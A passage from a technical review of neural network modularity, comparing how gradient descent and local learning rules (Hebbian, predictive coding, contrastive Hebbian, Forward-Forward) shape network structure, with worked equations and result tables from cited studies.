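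It also appeared in signals that change over time. In recurrent networks that had to produce two oscillations, neurons mixed the two if one frequency was a whole-number multiple of the other and separated them if the ratio of the frequencies was irrational. At a ratio of 1:2, for example, cos t is at its lowest when cos 2t is at its highest, so one corner of the square is empty. With an irrational ratio, the oscillations eventually come close to every combination of values.

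In another simulation, networks tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each neuron encoded the position of one object. The third object's neurons would look mixed to an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects, because its position was correlated with the other two. Some neurons may therefore appear mixed because the experimenter has left out a variable.

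These results agree qualitatively with the theory, but the exact condition applies only to the linear model. The results also concern representational modularity, not the connections between neurons.

### Noise that grows with activity

Qian and colleagues did look at connections. They trained networks by gradient descent to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and started with every connection between neighbouring layers, so nothing in the architecture separated the functions. During training, random noise disturbed each neuron's activity h. Its standard deviation was

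0.1 · |h|^(α/2)

With α = 0, the noise is additive, so its size doesn't depend on the neuron's activity. With α = 1, its variance is proportional to activity, as it roughly is in many real neurons (Poisson noise). With α = 2, the noise is multiplicative, so its standard deviation is proportional to activity. For a neuron with an activity of 4, the standard deviations in the three cases are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

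Networks with additive noise or no noise did not become modular. With Poisson or multiplicative noise, the connections divided into four clear groups, one for each function, as measured by the gaps between eigenvalues. More noise made the groups clearer, but the networks computed the functions less accurately.

To explain the difference, Qian and colleagues calculated how much the noise in a hidden layer adds to the squared error. The noise reaches the output through the outgoing weights W, so on average it adds

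σ² · Σ W²|h|^α

where σ is the strength of the noise. With additive noise, the activity drops out of the formula and leaves only the sum of the squared weights. This is the ordinary L2 weight penalty, also known as weight decay, which engineers have used for decades.

The weight penalty can't favour modules because it stays the same when the code is rotated. In the tidy code for brightness and pitch, the outgoing weights are 1 and 0 for one neuron and 0 and 1 for the other, so their squares add up to 2. In the code that uses the scaled sum and difference, all four weights are about 0.71 or −0.71, and their squares also add up to 2. Every other rotation gives the same total, so training with this penalty doesn't push a network towards the tidy code.

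When noise grows with activity, the constants that keep activity above zero matter again. If brightness and pitch are spread evenly over the full square and α = 2, the sum in the formula averages 2.67 for the tidy code and 4.67 for the mixed one, because the mixed neurons need larger constants. Without the constants, it would average 0.67 for both. This fits a control experiment by Qian and colleagues, in which a linear network with multiplicative noise and no constants formed no modules.

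They then removed the noise and added its average effect to the objective as a "weighted-activity" penalty, the sum of W²h² over every connection. The penalty for a neuron's activity therefore grows with the strength of its outgoing connections and is zero if it has none. They compared this penalty with others on the same four functions.

| Added to training | Four modules? | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
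| L2 weight penalty | no | |
| Penalty on activity alone | yes | some neurons stop responding permanently |
| Weighted-activity penalty | yes | |
| Dropout | yes | |
| L1 penalty (sum of the absolute weights) | unclear | so few connections that the measure became unstable |

Dropout works because switching off a neuron with probability p adds multiplicative noise with a mean square of p·h², where h is the neuron's activation. This may help explain why Filan and colleagues found tighter clusters in networks trained with dropout. The redundancy that Lange and colleagues proposed could also contribute.

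The activation function mattered too. The weighted-activity penalty produced much weaker modules with tanh and sigmoid neurons, whose activity levels off for large inputs, than with ReLU-type neurons.

Networks trained with the penalty could also form modules when the task required some mixing. In one version, the network had to combine two of the inputs before applying the four functions. The first layer combined those inputs, and the later layers kept all four functions separate. In another version, the network had to combine the outputs of two functions, and it did this only in the last layer. An engineer could use a network trained this way to see where the variables in a task interact.

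### The need for data

Qian and colleagues found that the number of examples the weighted-activity penalty needs to produce modules grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that the first output doesn't depend on the second input, they explain, the network needs examples that lie close together but differ in that input. If examples count as close when they fall in the same tenth of every input's range, there are 10,000 such regions with four inputs and 100 million with eight. The examples have to be dense enough to put several in one region.

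An engineer who already knew that the functions were separate could train four small networks, each on one input, with far less data. Qian and colleagues suggest that evolution slowly found the modules and that development builds them into each new brain, so an animal benefits from them without having to discover them in its lifetime.

One experiment tested the benefit of modularity by building modules into a network before training. The network had to learn a function shaped like a smooth bump over a disc, but its training examples came from only two opposite quarters of the disc. The modular network usually predicted the function correctly in the other two quarters too, while a fully connected network did not. In two or three runs out of 20, however, the modular network learned a different function that fitted the training examples equally well but was wrong elsewhere.

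Whether modules appear therefore depends on the data as well as the cost. Four independent, evenly sampled inputs are close to ideal for finding modules. Ordinary text and photographs have many more underlying variables, and no dataset covers all their combinations.

### Wiring cost in evolved networks

A penalty on connections can also produce modules. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks that received an image of eight pixels. Certain patterns in the left and right halves counted as objects, and the network had to answer whether both halves contained one. In 50 runs, selection depended only on accuracy. In another 50, it also favoured a low connection cost (the sum of the squared connection lengths), although the cost influenced selection only a quarter of the time.

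After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The median network was 100% correct with the cost and 98% correct without it. Networks evolved with the cost also adapted faster when Clune and colleagues changed the question to whether either half contained an object. They took a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

To see why accuracy alone hadn't produced modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the most accurate network at each combination of modularity (Q) and cost. They found perfectly accurate networks at both high and low modularity, so selection for accuracy did not favour modular ones, but the lowest-cost perfect networks were modular.

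Some of the increase in Q probably has little to do with the task. The cost also raised Q when the network had to answer whether any four pixels were on, a question that has no separate parts. Even among random networks, those with a lower cost tended to have a higher Q. The division of the inputs is better evidence that the modules reflect the task, because the most modular split put the left and right pixels in different groups in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it. The benefit didn't depend on having the left and right pixels far apart, since the median Q was still 0.35 with the pixels in random positions.

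Connection costs can also produce modules within modules. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) reports that networks evolved with a cost became hierarchical, while those without one did not, even on tasks with a hierarchical structure.

### A connection cost with Hebbian learning

Clune and colleagues' networks didn't learn during their lifetimes. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, added Hebbian learning. Evolution determined the wiring, and the connections between ordinary neurons then changed with experience:

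Δw = 0.04 · m · hᵢ · hⱼ

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activities of the two neurons. The signal m, which ranges from −1 to 1, comes from special neurons that can turn learning on or off, or reverse it.

The networks had to learn which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous. Four foods appeared in summer and four others in winter, and the seasons alternated for three years. After eating, a network received a reward or punishment signal. A network that overwrote its summer knowledge during winter would have to learn it again the next summer.

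A penalty for each connection raised median performance from 0.78 to 0.94, on a scale where eating everything or nothing scores 0.5. The reward and punishment inputs were in a different module from the food inputs in 31% of runs with the penalty, compared with 4% without it. When Ellefsen and colleagues erased what the networks had learned at the end of each season, networks with and without the penalty both scored 0.91, so the penalty had helped mainly by protecting old knowledge. Ellefsen and colleagues add that this protection could come from having fewer connections rather than from modules, since the penalty cut the median number from 82 to 35.5.

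They also fixed m at 1, which leaves a plain Hebbian rule. The connection cost still raised Q from 0.26 to 0.33, but performance rose only from 0.70 to 0.72, so modules were of little use to networks that couldn't control when they learned.

The experiment shows that a connection cost can increase modularity in networks that learn by a local rule. It provides little evidence about whether the rule itself builds modules, because mutations added and removed the connections and the Hebbian rule only changed their strengths. Ellefsen and colleagues leave open whether any "modular plasticity" rules would produce modules during an animal's lifetime.

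### Wiring cost during gradient training

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) adds a wiring cost to gradient descent. In an ordinary network, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes neither the error nor the usual penalties, so nothing in training pushes neurons that work together to end up side by side. In a brain, moving one of these neurons away from the others would require a longer fibre.

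Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, gives every neuron a position and adds a penalty to the error:

λ · Σ d·|w|

Here w is the weight of a connection and d is its length. A constant A multiplies the sideways part of the length. If A is zero, all connections between layers have the same length, and the penalty becomes the ordinary L1 penalty, which removes weak connections wherever they are.

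Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections, so the method also swaps neurons. Suppose two input neurons are at positions 0 and 1, and each has one connection, of weight 1, to the hidden neuron at the opposite position. With A = 2 and a distance of 0.1 between the layers, each connection is 2.1 long, for a total of 4.2. Swapping the hidden neurons reduces the total to 0.2 without changing what the network computes. Gradient descent could only reach this arrangement by weakening useful connections and growing new ones. Every 200 steps, the program takes the neurons with the strongest connections and makes the swap that shortens the wiring most.

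Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on a regression problem. The L1 penalty alone gave a sparse network with no clear modules. Adding either the distance penalty or the swaps made the network easier to read, and adding both split it into two clearly separate parts.

The method often uncovered the structure of a formula. A network trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which have no inputs in common, split into two parallel networks. Another, trained to compute x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², calculated each square once and used it for every output that needed it. This reuse is encouraging, since Csordás and colleagues had found that ordinary networks learned addition separately for each of two pairs of numbers. But it was an easier case, because the outputs shared the same squares of the same inputs.

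Modules with separate connections didn't always have separate functions. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 (keeping only the remainder after division by 59) developed three parallel modules, each of which contributed to every answer. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters who correct each other's errors.

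The wiring cost made some networks less accurate. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. On the three formula tasks, the error stayed small but was 1.3 to 11 times as large as without the method. Most of the tasks were also small enough for a person to recognise the modules in a diagram, which is how Liu and colleagues identified them.

### Growing modules in a recurrent network

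In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a recurrent network, in which hidden neurons also send signals to one another. They arranged 400 hidden neurons in a 20-by-20 grid and trained the network on 20 cognitive tasks based on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks shared some steps, so the same neurons could be useful for several of them. Training left about 100 important neurons, mostly in the middle of the grid.

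The researchers grouped these neurons by how much their activity varied in each task. To check whether neurons from the same group were close together, they measured the average size of the groups and the share of neurons with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours. They compared the results with those from 10,000 shuffles of the neurons' positions. Only the network with the distance penalty and swaps was clearly more clustered than its shuffled copies, unlike networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty.

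The contrast partly follows from the method, since a neuron's position matters only when training penalises distance. Networks trained without that penalty can still form groups of neurons with similar activity, as earlier studies of these tasks found. The penalty concentrated each group in one area and made most of the strong connections short.

The result also held for 84 harder tasks, which require more communication between the hidden neurons. On these tasks, networks trained with the distance penalty were about as accurate as those trained with an L1 penalty at the same sparsity. In the 20-task experiment on the grid, the distance penalty had given a better balance of accuracy and sparsity.

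The researchers did not remove each group to see which tasks failed, so it isn't clear that the groups are functional modules by that test. In Béna and Goodman's networks, structural modules didn't guarantee separate functions, and location may not guarantee them either.

### Modules without a physical cost

Data can sometimes produce modules without any wiring cost. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, studied tasks in which the right response to an object depends on the situation, as when a shopper chooses a ripe banana to eat today but an unripe one for later in the week.

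Let r be 1 for a ripe banana and −1 for an unripe one, and let c be 1 for today and −1 for later. The shopper should choose the banana when r and c are equal. No weighted sum of r and c separates the two right choices from the two wrong ones, so the network needs hidden neurons that combine them. One solution uses the neurons

h₁ = max(0, r + c − 1) and h₂ = max(0, −r − c − 1)

The first neuron is active only for ripe bananas today, and the second only for unripe bananas later. Each neuron is therefore active in one context, and the network can add their activities to get the answer.

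Johnston and Fusi gave their networks three variables that mattered for the decision, four that did not, and two contexts. They varied how the input represented these variables. Each variable had its own direction in a low-dimensional input, while each unit in a high-dimensional input responded to a particular combination of values, such as "ripe", "banana" and "today".

Networks formed a separate group of neurons for each context mainly when their inputs were low-dimensional. A high-dimensional input already contains the combinations that the task requires, so the hidden layer doesn't have to create them. Depending on the number of tasks, networks with high-dimensional inputs either had no clear organisation or used the same neurons in different contexts, but with different directions of activity. The second arrangement resembles the separable directions that Saha and colleagues found in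 networks whose individual neurons looked entangled.

Networks with modules learned new contexts faster than unstructured networks when these were related to the old ones, but more slowly when they were unrelated. In a later version of the work, *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi present context-dependent tasks as one example of complex behaviour that can lead to modules.

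Mixed neurons can arise for different reasons. In Dorrell and colleagues' model, mixing saves energy when some combinations of variables never occur. In Johnston and Fusi's task, a neuron has to combine the banana's ripeness with the context because the answer depends on both.

### Local rules under the same costs

None of these studies compared gradient descent with a local rule in matched networks under the same costs. Some older evidence suggests that the learning rule could matter. Clune and colleagues cite an experiment in which a penalty on connection length made networks more modular under one learning algorithm, and a later study that failed to find the effect with other algorithms.

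Dorrell and colleagues' theorem suggests a sharper test. It describes the optimal code however a network reaches it, so a local rule that minimises the same objective should produce the same code. A network trained with that rule should separate brightness and pitch on the full square and mix them when enough of the corners are missing. If it kept them separate even then, the rule itself would be making the network more modular. Hebbian learning and Oja's rule may well depart from the theory's predictions, since neither requires the network to recover every variable.

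Inoue and colleagues' tests of compact codes showed why the comparison would also need the same constraints on both networks, such as non-negative activity or competition between neurons.

A local rule could include some of these costs. The wiring penalty shrinks each connection at a rate set by its length, which a synapse could in principle do without information from the rest of the network. The swaps are harder to imagine in a brain, because they require comparing the total wiring before and after two neurons change places.

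The weighted-activity penalty is only partly local. It reduces an outgoing connection's weight W in proportion to W·h², which depends only on that weight and the sending neuron's activity, h. But the penalty also changes the neuron's incoming connections, by an amount that depends on the strengths of all its outgoing ones. An incoming synapse would need to receive that information from the neuron's output side, as it would in backpropagation.

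## The view that successful local rules behave like gradient descent

Some local rules deliver information about a neuron's outputs to its incoming synapses, which weakens the contrast between local learning and gradient descent. A rule can be local and also follow the gradient, because "local" describes the signals a synapse uses and "gradient" describes the direction in which the weights change. Backpropagation is local at the output weights, so the difficulty is in the hidden layers. *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* points out that updates there can also be local if feedback connections carry the gradient to each neuron, though this again requires feedback weights that mirror the forward ones.

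On this view, local rules that learn well do so because they approximately follow the gradient. If that is right, we have little reason to expect them to produce different modules from those produced by gradient descent.

### Contrastive Hebbian learning with weak feedback

Xie and Seung (2003), in *Equivalence of Backpropagation and Contrastive Hebbian Learning in a Layered Network*, proved that contrastive Hebbian learning becomes backpropagation as the feedback connections weaken. The proof is easiest to follow in the two-layer linear network that Cao and colleagues use. The weights W₁ lead from the input x to the hidden neurons, and the weights W₂ lead from there to the output:

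ŷ = W₂W₁x

Here ŷ is the network's output and y is the correct answer. Feedback connections carry the output's activity back through the same weights, W₂ᵀ, multiplied by a feedback strength γ. The hidden activity is h⁻ in the free phase and h⁺ in the clamped phase, when the correct answer replaces the output:

h⁻ = W₁x + γW₂ᵀŷ

h⁺ = W₁x + γW₂ᵀy

Subtracting one from the other leaves γW₂ᵀ(y − ŷ), which is the output error sent back through the forward weights and shrunk by γ. The first-layer rule divides the difference between the two phases' Hebbian products by γ:

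ΔW₁ = (h⁺ − h⁻)xᵀ/γ = W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ

This is exactly the change that backpropagation would make. The second layer has a leftover term:

ΔW₂ = yh⁺ᵀ − ŷh⁻ᵀ = (y − ŷ)(W₁x)ᵀ + γ(yyᵀ − ŷŷᵀ)W₂

The first part is backpropagation's change, and the second disappears as γ approaches zero.

The network with two hidden neurons from the start of the report had hidden activities of 0.5 and 1, output weights of 2 and −1, an output of 0 and a target of 1. With γ = 0.1, clamping the output moves the hidden activities to 0.7 and 0.9. Dividing the changes in activity by γ gives 2 and −1, the same error terms that backpropagation gave. The output weights change in proportion to 0.7 and 0.9, whereas backpropagation would use 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.01, the clamped activities are 0.52 and 0.99, which are closer to backpropagation's values. With γ = 1, they are 2.5 and 0, so the update is very different from backpropagation's.

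Xie and Seung's proof also covers networks with many layers and nonlinear hidden neurons. Each step back from the output multiplies the signal by γ, so the rule has to use larger learning rates for layers further from the output. With γ = 0.1, the signal five layers back is 100,000 times smaller than at the output. Xie and Seung concede that noise would then disrupt learning, and that stronger feedback would make the match with backpropagation less accurate. The proof also assumes mirrored feedback weights, which leaves the weight transport problem unsolved, and output neurons that are linear. (Sigmoid outputs work too, if the comparison is with backpropagation on cross-entropy.)

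They tested the result on 5,000 handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. The learning curves were very similar to backpropagation's at γ = 0.05 and 0.1 but differed at 0.5.

Contrastive Hebbian learning still performs gradient descent when the feedback is strong, provided its clamped and free phases settle into compatible states. It descends the difference between the network's "energy" in the two phases, where energy is a function of the activity that falls as the network settles. With weak feedback, this difference equals the squared error, so strengthening the feedback changes the objective. Cao and colleagues treat gradient descent as one point in a space of learning rules, and they found that other points can produce different internal representations.

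### Predictive coding and differences in activity

Predictive coding approximates backpropagation in another way. In *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, Whittington and Bogacz (2017) fix the network's input and correct output and let the neurons in between settle. Each hidden neuron's own error neuron pulls it toward the activity predicted from the input, while the error neurons in the next layer push it toward activity that would reduce their errors. When these influences balance, the errors follow the same layer-by-layer formula as backpropagation's error terms.

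The two methods can still change the weights differently, because settling alters the activities in the formula. In the small network, the hidden activities move from 0.5 and 1 to 0.83 each. The two output weights then change by equal amounts, whereas backpropagation would change the second twice as much as the first.

Whittington and Bogacz identify conditions under which this difference shrinks. If the network already predicts the answer perfectly, neither method changes anything, and if it is nearly right, settling hardly moves the hidden neurons, so the changes are similar. The changes also become similar if the network treats the correct answer as very noisy, because fixing the output then barely affects the other neurons. Raising the assumed variance from 1 to 100 in the small network brings the settled activities to 0.52 and 0.99. It also makes the errors much smaller, so the learning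 rate must be higher to compensate. Whittington and Bogacz admit that learning from such tiny signals is less plausible in a brain.

But good performance didn't depend on the high variance. On handwritten digits, networks with two hidden layers of 600 neurons reached a validation error of 1.7% to 1.8% with backpropagation and with predictive coding at either variance. Predictive coding therefore matched backpropagation more closely in performance than in individual updates. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* treats the settling as an advantage over backpropagation.

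Contrastive Hebbian learning and predictive coding work for a similar reason. When a settled network with suitable feedback receives a small nudge toward the correct output, each neuron's activity shifts in proportion to its backpropagation error term. A broader proposal about the brain builds on this idea: feedback connections in the cortex would change the activity of neurons in earlier areas, and the differences would approximate the error signals those neurons need in order to learn, without a separate backward pass. The proposal requires only a useful approximation, so it could be true even if the brain doesn't meet the exact conditions in the proofs, but that also makes it harder to test.

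### Hebbian updates as gradients

The connection also runs the other way. *Hebbian learning with gradients* (2021) gives losses whose gradients are exactly the updates of plain Hebbian learning, Oja's rule and a related rule called instar, which moves a neuron's weights toward the inputs that activate it. For a linear neuron with activity h = w·x, one loss that works for the plain rule is

loss = −½h²

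Its slope with respect to w is −h·x, so gradient descent changes w in proportion to h·x, which is the Hebbian update. Adding ½c‖w‖² gives the update for Oja's rule, h·x − h²·w, if c is set to the current value of h² and treated as a constant when computing the slope.

This makes Hebbian learning easy to run with standard software, but not a way to solve a task. The plain Hebbian loss falls whenever the neuron becomes more active, whatever the right answer is. In a network with several layers, the updates stay Hebbian only if the program prevents each layer's loss from changing the layers below. The Oja version doesn't descend a single fixed loss, because c changes at every step. Almost any update can be written as a gradient in this way, so the useful comparison is with the gradient of the network's error on its task.

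The multilayer Hebbian networks in the same paper tended to learn large, simple features in their higher layers. Having a gradient therefore didn't give them the increasingly complex features that a deep network needs.

### Gradient descent that looks Hebbian

Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Emergence of Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Non-Local Learners*, found another connection, which appears at the end of training. Many networks learn with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Once the weights have stopped changing on average, the learning signal must cancel the shrinkage.

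Suppose a weight of 2 loses 1% of its value at each step. To hold it steady, the learning signal has to add 0.02. A Hebbian rule would also increase this weight, because with a positive weight the activities at its two ends tend to rise and fall together. If the weight were −2, both would make it more negative. More generally, if λ is the strength of weight decay and W the weights into a layer, the average learning signal at rest is λW. Its overlap with the average Hebbian update is

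λ · ⟨‖h‖²⟩

where h is the input that each neuron in the layer receives through W. This is positive unless the layer is silent, whatever rule produced the learning signal.

Koplow and colleagues measured the overlap as a cosine, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the averages for a small network trained to copy the outputs of another network. Adam is a common variant of gradient descent. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through fixed random weights.

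| Learning signal | No weight decay | Decay of 0.0005 | Decay of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Adam | −0.02 | 0.66 | weights collapsed to zero |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Random network | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the last row, which is the most informative, the signal came from an untrained network with no information about the task, and its sign was chosen to keep the weights near a set overall size. The other network couldn't learn anything from this signal, yet with enough weight decay the signal looked half Hebbian.

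Noise has the opposite effect because random disturbances to the weights tend to make them larger. The gradient then has to shrink them, which looks anti-Hebbian. In the experiments, the boundary between the Hebbian and anti-Hebbian regimes followed the predicted curve, along which the decay is proportional to the variance of the noise. Networks that generalised well usually showed little alignment of either kind.

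These results apply only once training has settled, and the proof covers only ordinary weight decay. In larger networks, some layers became more anti-Hebbian as the decay increased, which Koplow and colleagues can't yet explain. They also didn't find the resemblance in reverse. When they trained networks with Oja's rule or a normalised Hebbian rule, the updates did not align with the gradient at the end of training, and the networks performed poorly.

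The finding mostly affects what neuroscientists can infer from synapses. If gradient descent can produce Hebbian-looking changes, seeing them in a brain doesn't rule out gradient descent there. But even a useless learning rule can look Hebbian on average, so the resemblance is no reason to expect networks trained by Hebbian learning and by gradient descent to have similar parts.

### A gradient-based account of the cortex

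*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) goes further and argues that the cortex approximates backpropagation. O'Reilly starts from the fact that backpropagation trains large language models and nearly every other powerful network. Hebbian learning picks up patterns of shared activity, but O'Reilly sees no reason to expect that it can train many layers. O'Reilly concludes that the cortex must use something like backpropagation, and then looks for a biological mechanism.

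The mechanism resembles contrastive Hebbian learning, with a prediction in place of the free phase and the actual outcome in place of the clamped phase. Both appear in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the visual cortex. Many ordinary connections from higher cortical areas produce the prediction there, and then a few very strong connections from lower areas deliver the outcome in bursts, roughly every 100 to 200 milliseconds. The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other. Any difference between them spreads through the two-way connections between cortical areas, so each neuron's error is the change in its own activity.

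A synapse could detect this change by comparing a fast average of recent activity with a slow one. O'Reilly suggests that two competing enzymes do this. CaMKII, which strengthens synapses, would follow activity quickly, and DAPK1, which weakens them, would follow it slowly. If so, the synapse wouldn't need a separate signal for the phase. The need for such a signal was one of the objections to contrastive Hebbian learning.

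O'Reilly cites a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues that fits the idea. Jang's team stimulated pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation for 200 milliseconds at a time. In each half of that period, they stimulated each neuron at either 25 or 50 pulses per second. They repeated this ten times.

| First half | Second half | Effect on the synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per second | 50 per second | stronger |
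| 50 per second | 25 per second | weaker |
| 25 per second | 25 per second | no net change |
| 50 per second | 50 per second | no net change |

A simple Hebbian rule would predict the most strengthening in the last case, which had the most shared activity. The first two cases had the same total activity but opposite effects. This is good evidence that timing within the 200 milliseconds matters, at least in that preparation. It doesn't show that the change in a neuron's activity carries the right error in a living brain, or that the error stays accurate across several cortical areas.

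*Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020) describes a simulation in which a large model of the visual system used prediction errors of this kind to learn to group three-dimensional objects by shape, although its only task was to predict what it would see next. O'Reilly's claim that no other theory fits the evidence is deliberately provocative, by the paper's own description. The engineering argument is also weaker for brains than for computers, because engineers have chosen their hardware and tasks to suit backpropagation.

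If O'Reilly is right, the brain's modules formed under a rule close to gradient descent, and the contrast that motivates this report's question largely disappears. The modules would then have to be explained by genes, wiring, the senses or the predictions the cortex has to make.

### Local rules with an objective in each layer

Some local rules learn well without approximating the error at the output. *Self-supervised local learning rules learn the hidden hierarchical structure of high-dimensional data* (Delrocq, Zihan and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of rule on the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial data set in which each category is made up of high-level features, which are themselves combinations of simpler ones. One kind sends feedback directly from the output to each layer, and the other gives each layer its own objective, which requires no labels. All the direct-feedback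 rules failed, while the layerwise rules succeeded and needed no more data than supervised backpropagation.

Delrocq and colleagues trace the failure to "masking". Suppose a neuron in the first hidden layer excites neuron A and inhibits neuron B in the second layer, and both A and B raise the output. When the output is too low, the first-layer neuron should become more active if only A is active, and less active if only B is. Backpropagation handles both cases because a silent ReLU neuron has a slope of zero, which blocks the error on that path. Direct feedback reaches the first-layer neuron through one fixed weight, so it pushes the neuron in the same direction in both cases.

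Earlier work on direct feedback alignment also supports this view. In *Align, then memorise*, Refinetti, D'Ascoli and colleagues (2021) found that shallow networks trained with this method first adjust their weights until the approximate gradient lines up with the true one, and only then fit the data. The method is known to fail on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* reports poor results on transformers too, and tries to fix the problem by training the feedback weights to follow the gradient more closely.

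The success of the layerwise rules is harder to fit into this view. *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions* (2020) describes a rule that learns from the order of natural experience, in which one moment helps to predict the next. In a related rule for still images, each layer learns to give a high score to two altered copies of the same picture and a low score to a pair from different pictures, and no gradient passes between layers.

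These rules can still produce the same updates as backpropagation on a self-supervised objective at the top of the network. *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?* (Zihan, Delrocq et al., 2026) proves this for deep linear networks with orthonormal weights, which preserve the lengths of activity patterns and the angles between them. With the right comparison weights in each layer, a pair of patterns gets the same score in every layer, so an update that improves the score in one layer improves it by the same amount at the top.

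In a simulation with six layers of 128 neurons, the two updates were identical, as predicted. They became less similar, especially in the early layers, when Zihan and colleagues used ordinary random weights or nonlinear neurons. The theorem also requires every layer to have the same number of neurons, and the team couldn't extend it to the rescaling of activity that Forward-Forward needs between layers.

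They then modified the local rules to bring their updates closer to backpropagation's in nonlinear image networks. The variants that matched backpropagation more closely also classified images better. On three image data sets, the best variant performed as well as a comparable network trained by self-supervised backpropagation. This is the best evidence for the view from layerwise rules, though the modifications could also have helped for other reasons.

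Other layerwise rules remain far behind backpropagation. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) searched for update formulas on the digits 0 to 4, then used them to train a three-layer network on the digits 5 to 9. The average loss was 17.11 with the discovered rules, 5.50 with backpropagation, and 22.47 when the first two layers kept their initial weights, so the rules closed only about a third of the gap between leaving those layers untrained and using backpropagation.

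### When to expect different modules

Suppose two networks start with the same weights and receive the same data in the same order. One learns by backpropagation, and the other by a local rule that gives every weight nearly the same change. As long as the small differences don't build up, the networks will stay alike and should score similarly on any measure of modularity. Contrastive Hebbian learning with very weak feedback is one such rule. It might explain how a brain could learn, but there is no reason to expect it to build different modules than backpropagation does.

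Rough agreement with the gradient doesn't justify the same conclusion. A rule whose updates stay within 90 degrees of backpropagation's can lower the error and still produce a different network, because the same task can be solved with very different codes, such as the tidy and mixed ones for brightness and pitch. Two rules could therefore score the same on handwritten digits but produce networks with very different internal parts, and the accuracy figures that support this view can't rule that out.

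But departing from the gradient doesn't necessarily favour modules either. In the two-layer linear network, contrastive Hebbian learning favours neither the tidy code nor its rotated version, the scaled sum and difference, at any feedback strength. This is because rotating the starting weights rotates every later update in the same way, including the leftover term. A rule can push each neuron toward a single variable only if something in the network treats individual neurons differently from mixtures of them. Competition and a ban on negative activity can each do this, but both are also available under gradient descent.

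The question therefore remains open for rules that depart from the gradient, such as competitive Hebbian learning, loosely aligned feedback and Forward-Forward. Forward-Forward changes both the objective and how errors travel, so comparing it with ordinary supervised backpropagation can't separate the effects of the two changes. A fairer test would add a third network, trained by backpropagation through all its layers on a Forward-Forward objective at the top, much as Zihan and colleagues paired local and global versions of the same self-supervised loss.

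## Experiments that change the learning rule

Experiments that change the learning rule bear most directly on whether the rule shapes a network's parts, although most of them measured something other than modularity. Tosato and colleagues trained three networks close to those needed to test this: one with Forward-Forward, one with backpropagation on the same kind of objective, and one with ordinary backpropagation on cross-entropy. Other experiments make smaller changes to the rule, by mixing in some Hebbian learning or by altering the weights that carry the error back.

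### The Forward-Forward objective under two learning rules

Each of the three networks had three fully connected hidden layers of ReLU neurons. Each layer had 1,000 neurons for the data sets of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and 3,072 for photographs of house numbers and CIFAR-10. All four data sets have ten categories.

The two networks trained on goodness received the label as part of the picture. One of ten pixels in the top left corner was lit to show the category, and in a false example the wrong pixel was lit. Training lowered the loss

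log(1 + e^(G_false − G_correct))

where G is the goodness, here the length of a layer's activity vector. If a layer's G is 5 for the correct example and 3 for the false one, the loss is 0.13. If both are 5, it is 0.69.

Forward-Forward trains each layer on its own loss. The backpropagation version computes a single loss from the goodness of the whole network and passes the gradient through every layer. It can therefore reduce an early layer's goodness if that helps a later layer, which Forward-Forward can't do.

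Tosato and colleagues scored each layer with Hoyer's sparsity index, where 1 is the sparsest possible code. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Training | Layer | Digits | Clothing | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward | 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | 2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| | 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Backpropagation on goodness | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
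| | 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| | 3 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 1 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| | 2 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| | 3 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

In the first two layers, both networks trained on goodness were much sparser than the one trained with ordinary backpropagation. The third layer stayed fairly sparse under Forward-Forward but became dense when backpropagation optimised the same goodness globally. Sparsity also came with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Forward-Forward reached 48.4%, backpropagation on goodness 52.1% and ordinary backpropagation 56.4%. On digits, the figures were 94.0%, 96.9% and 98.2%.

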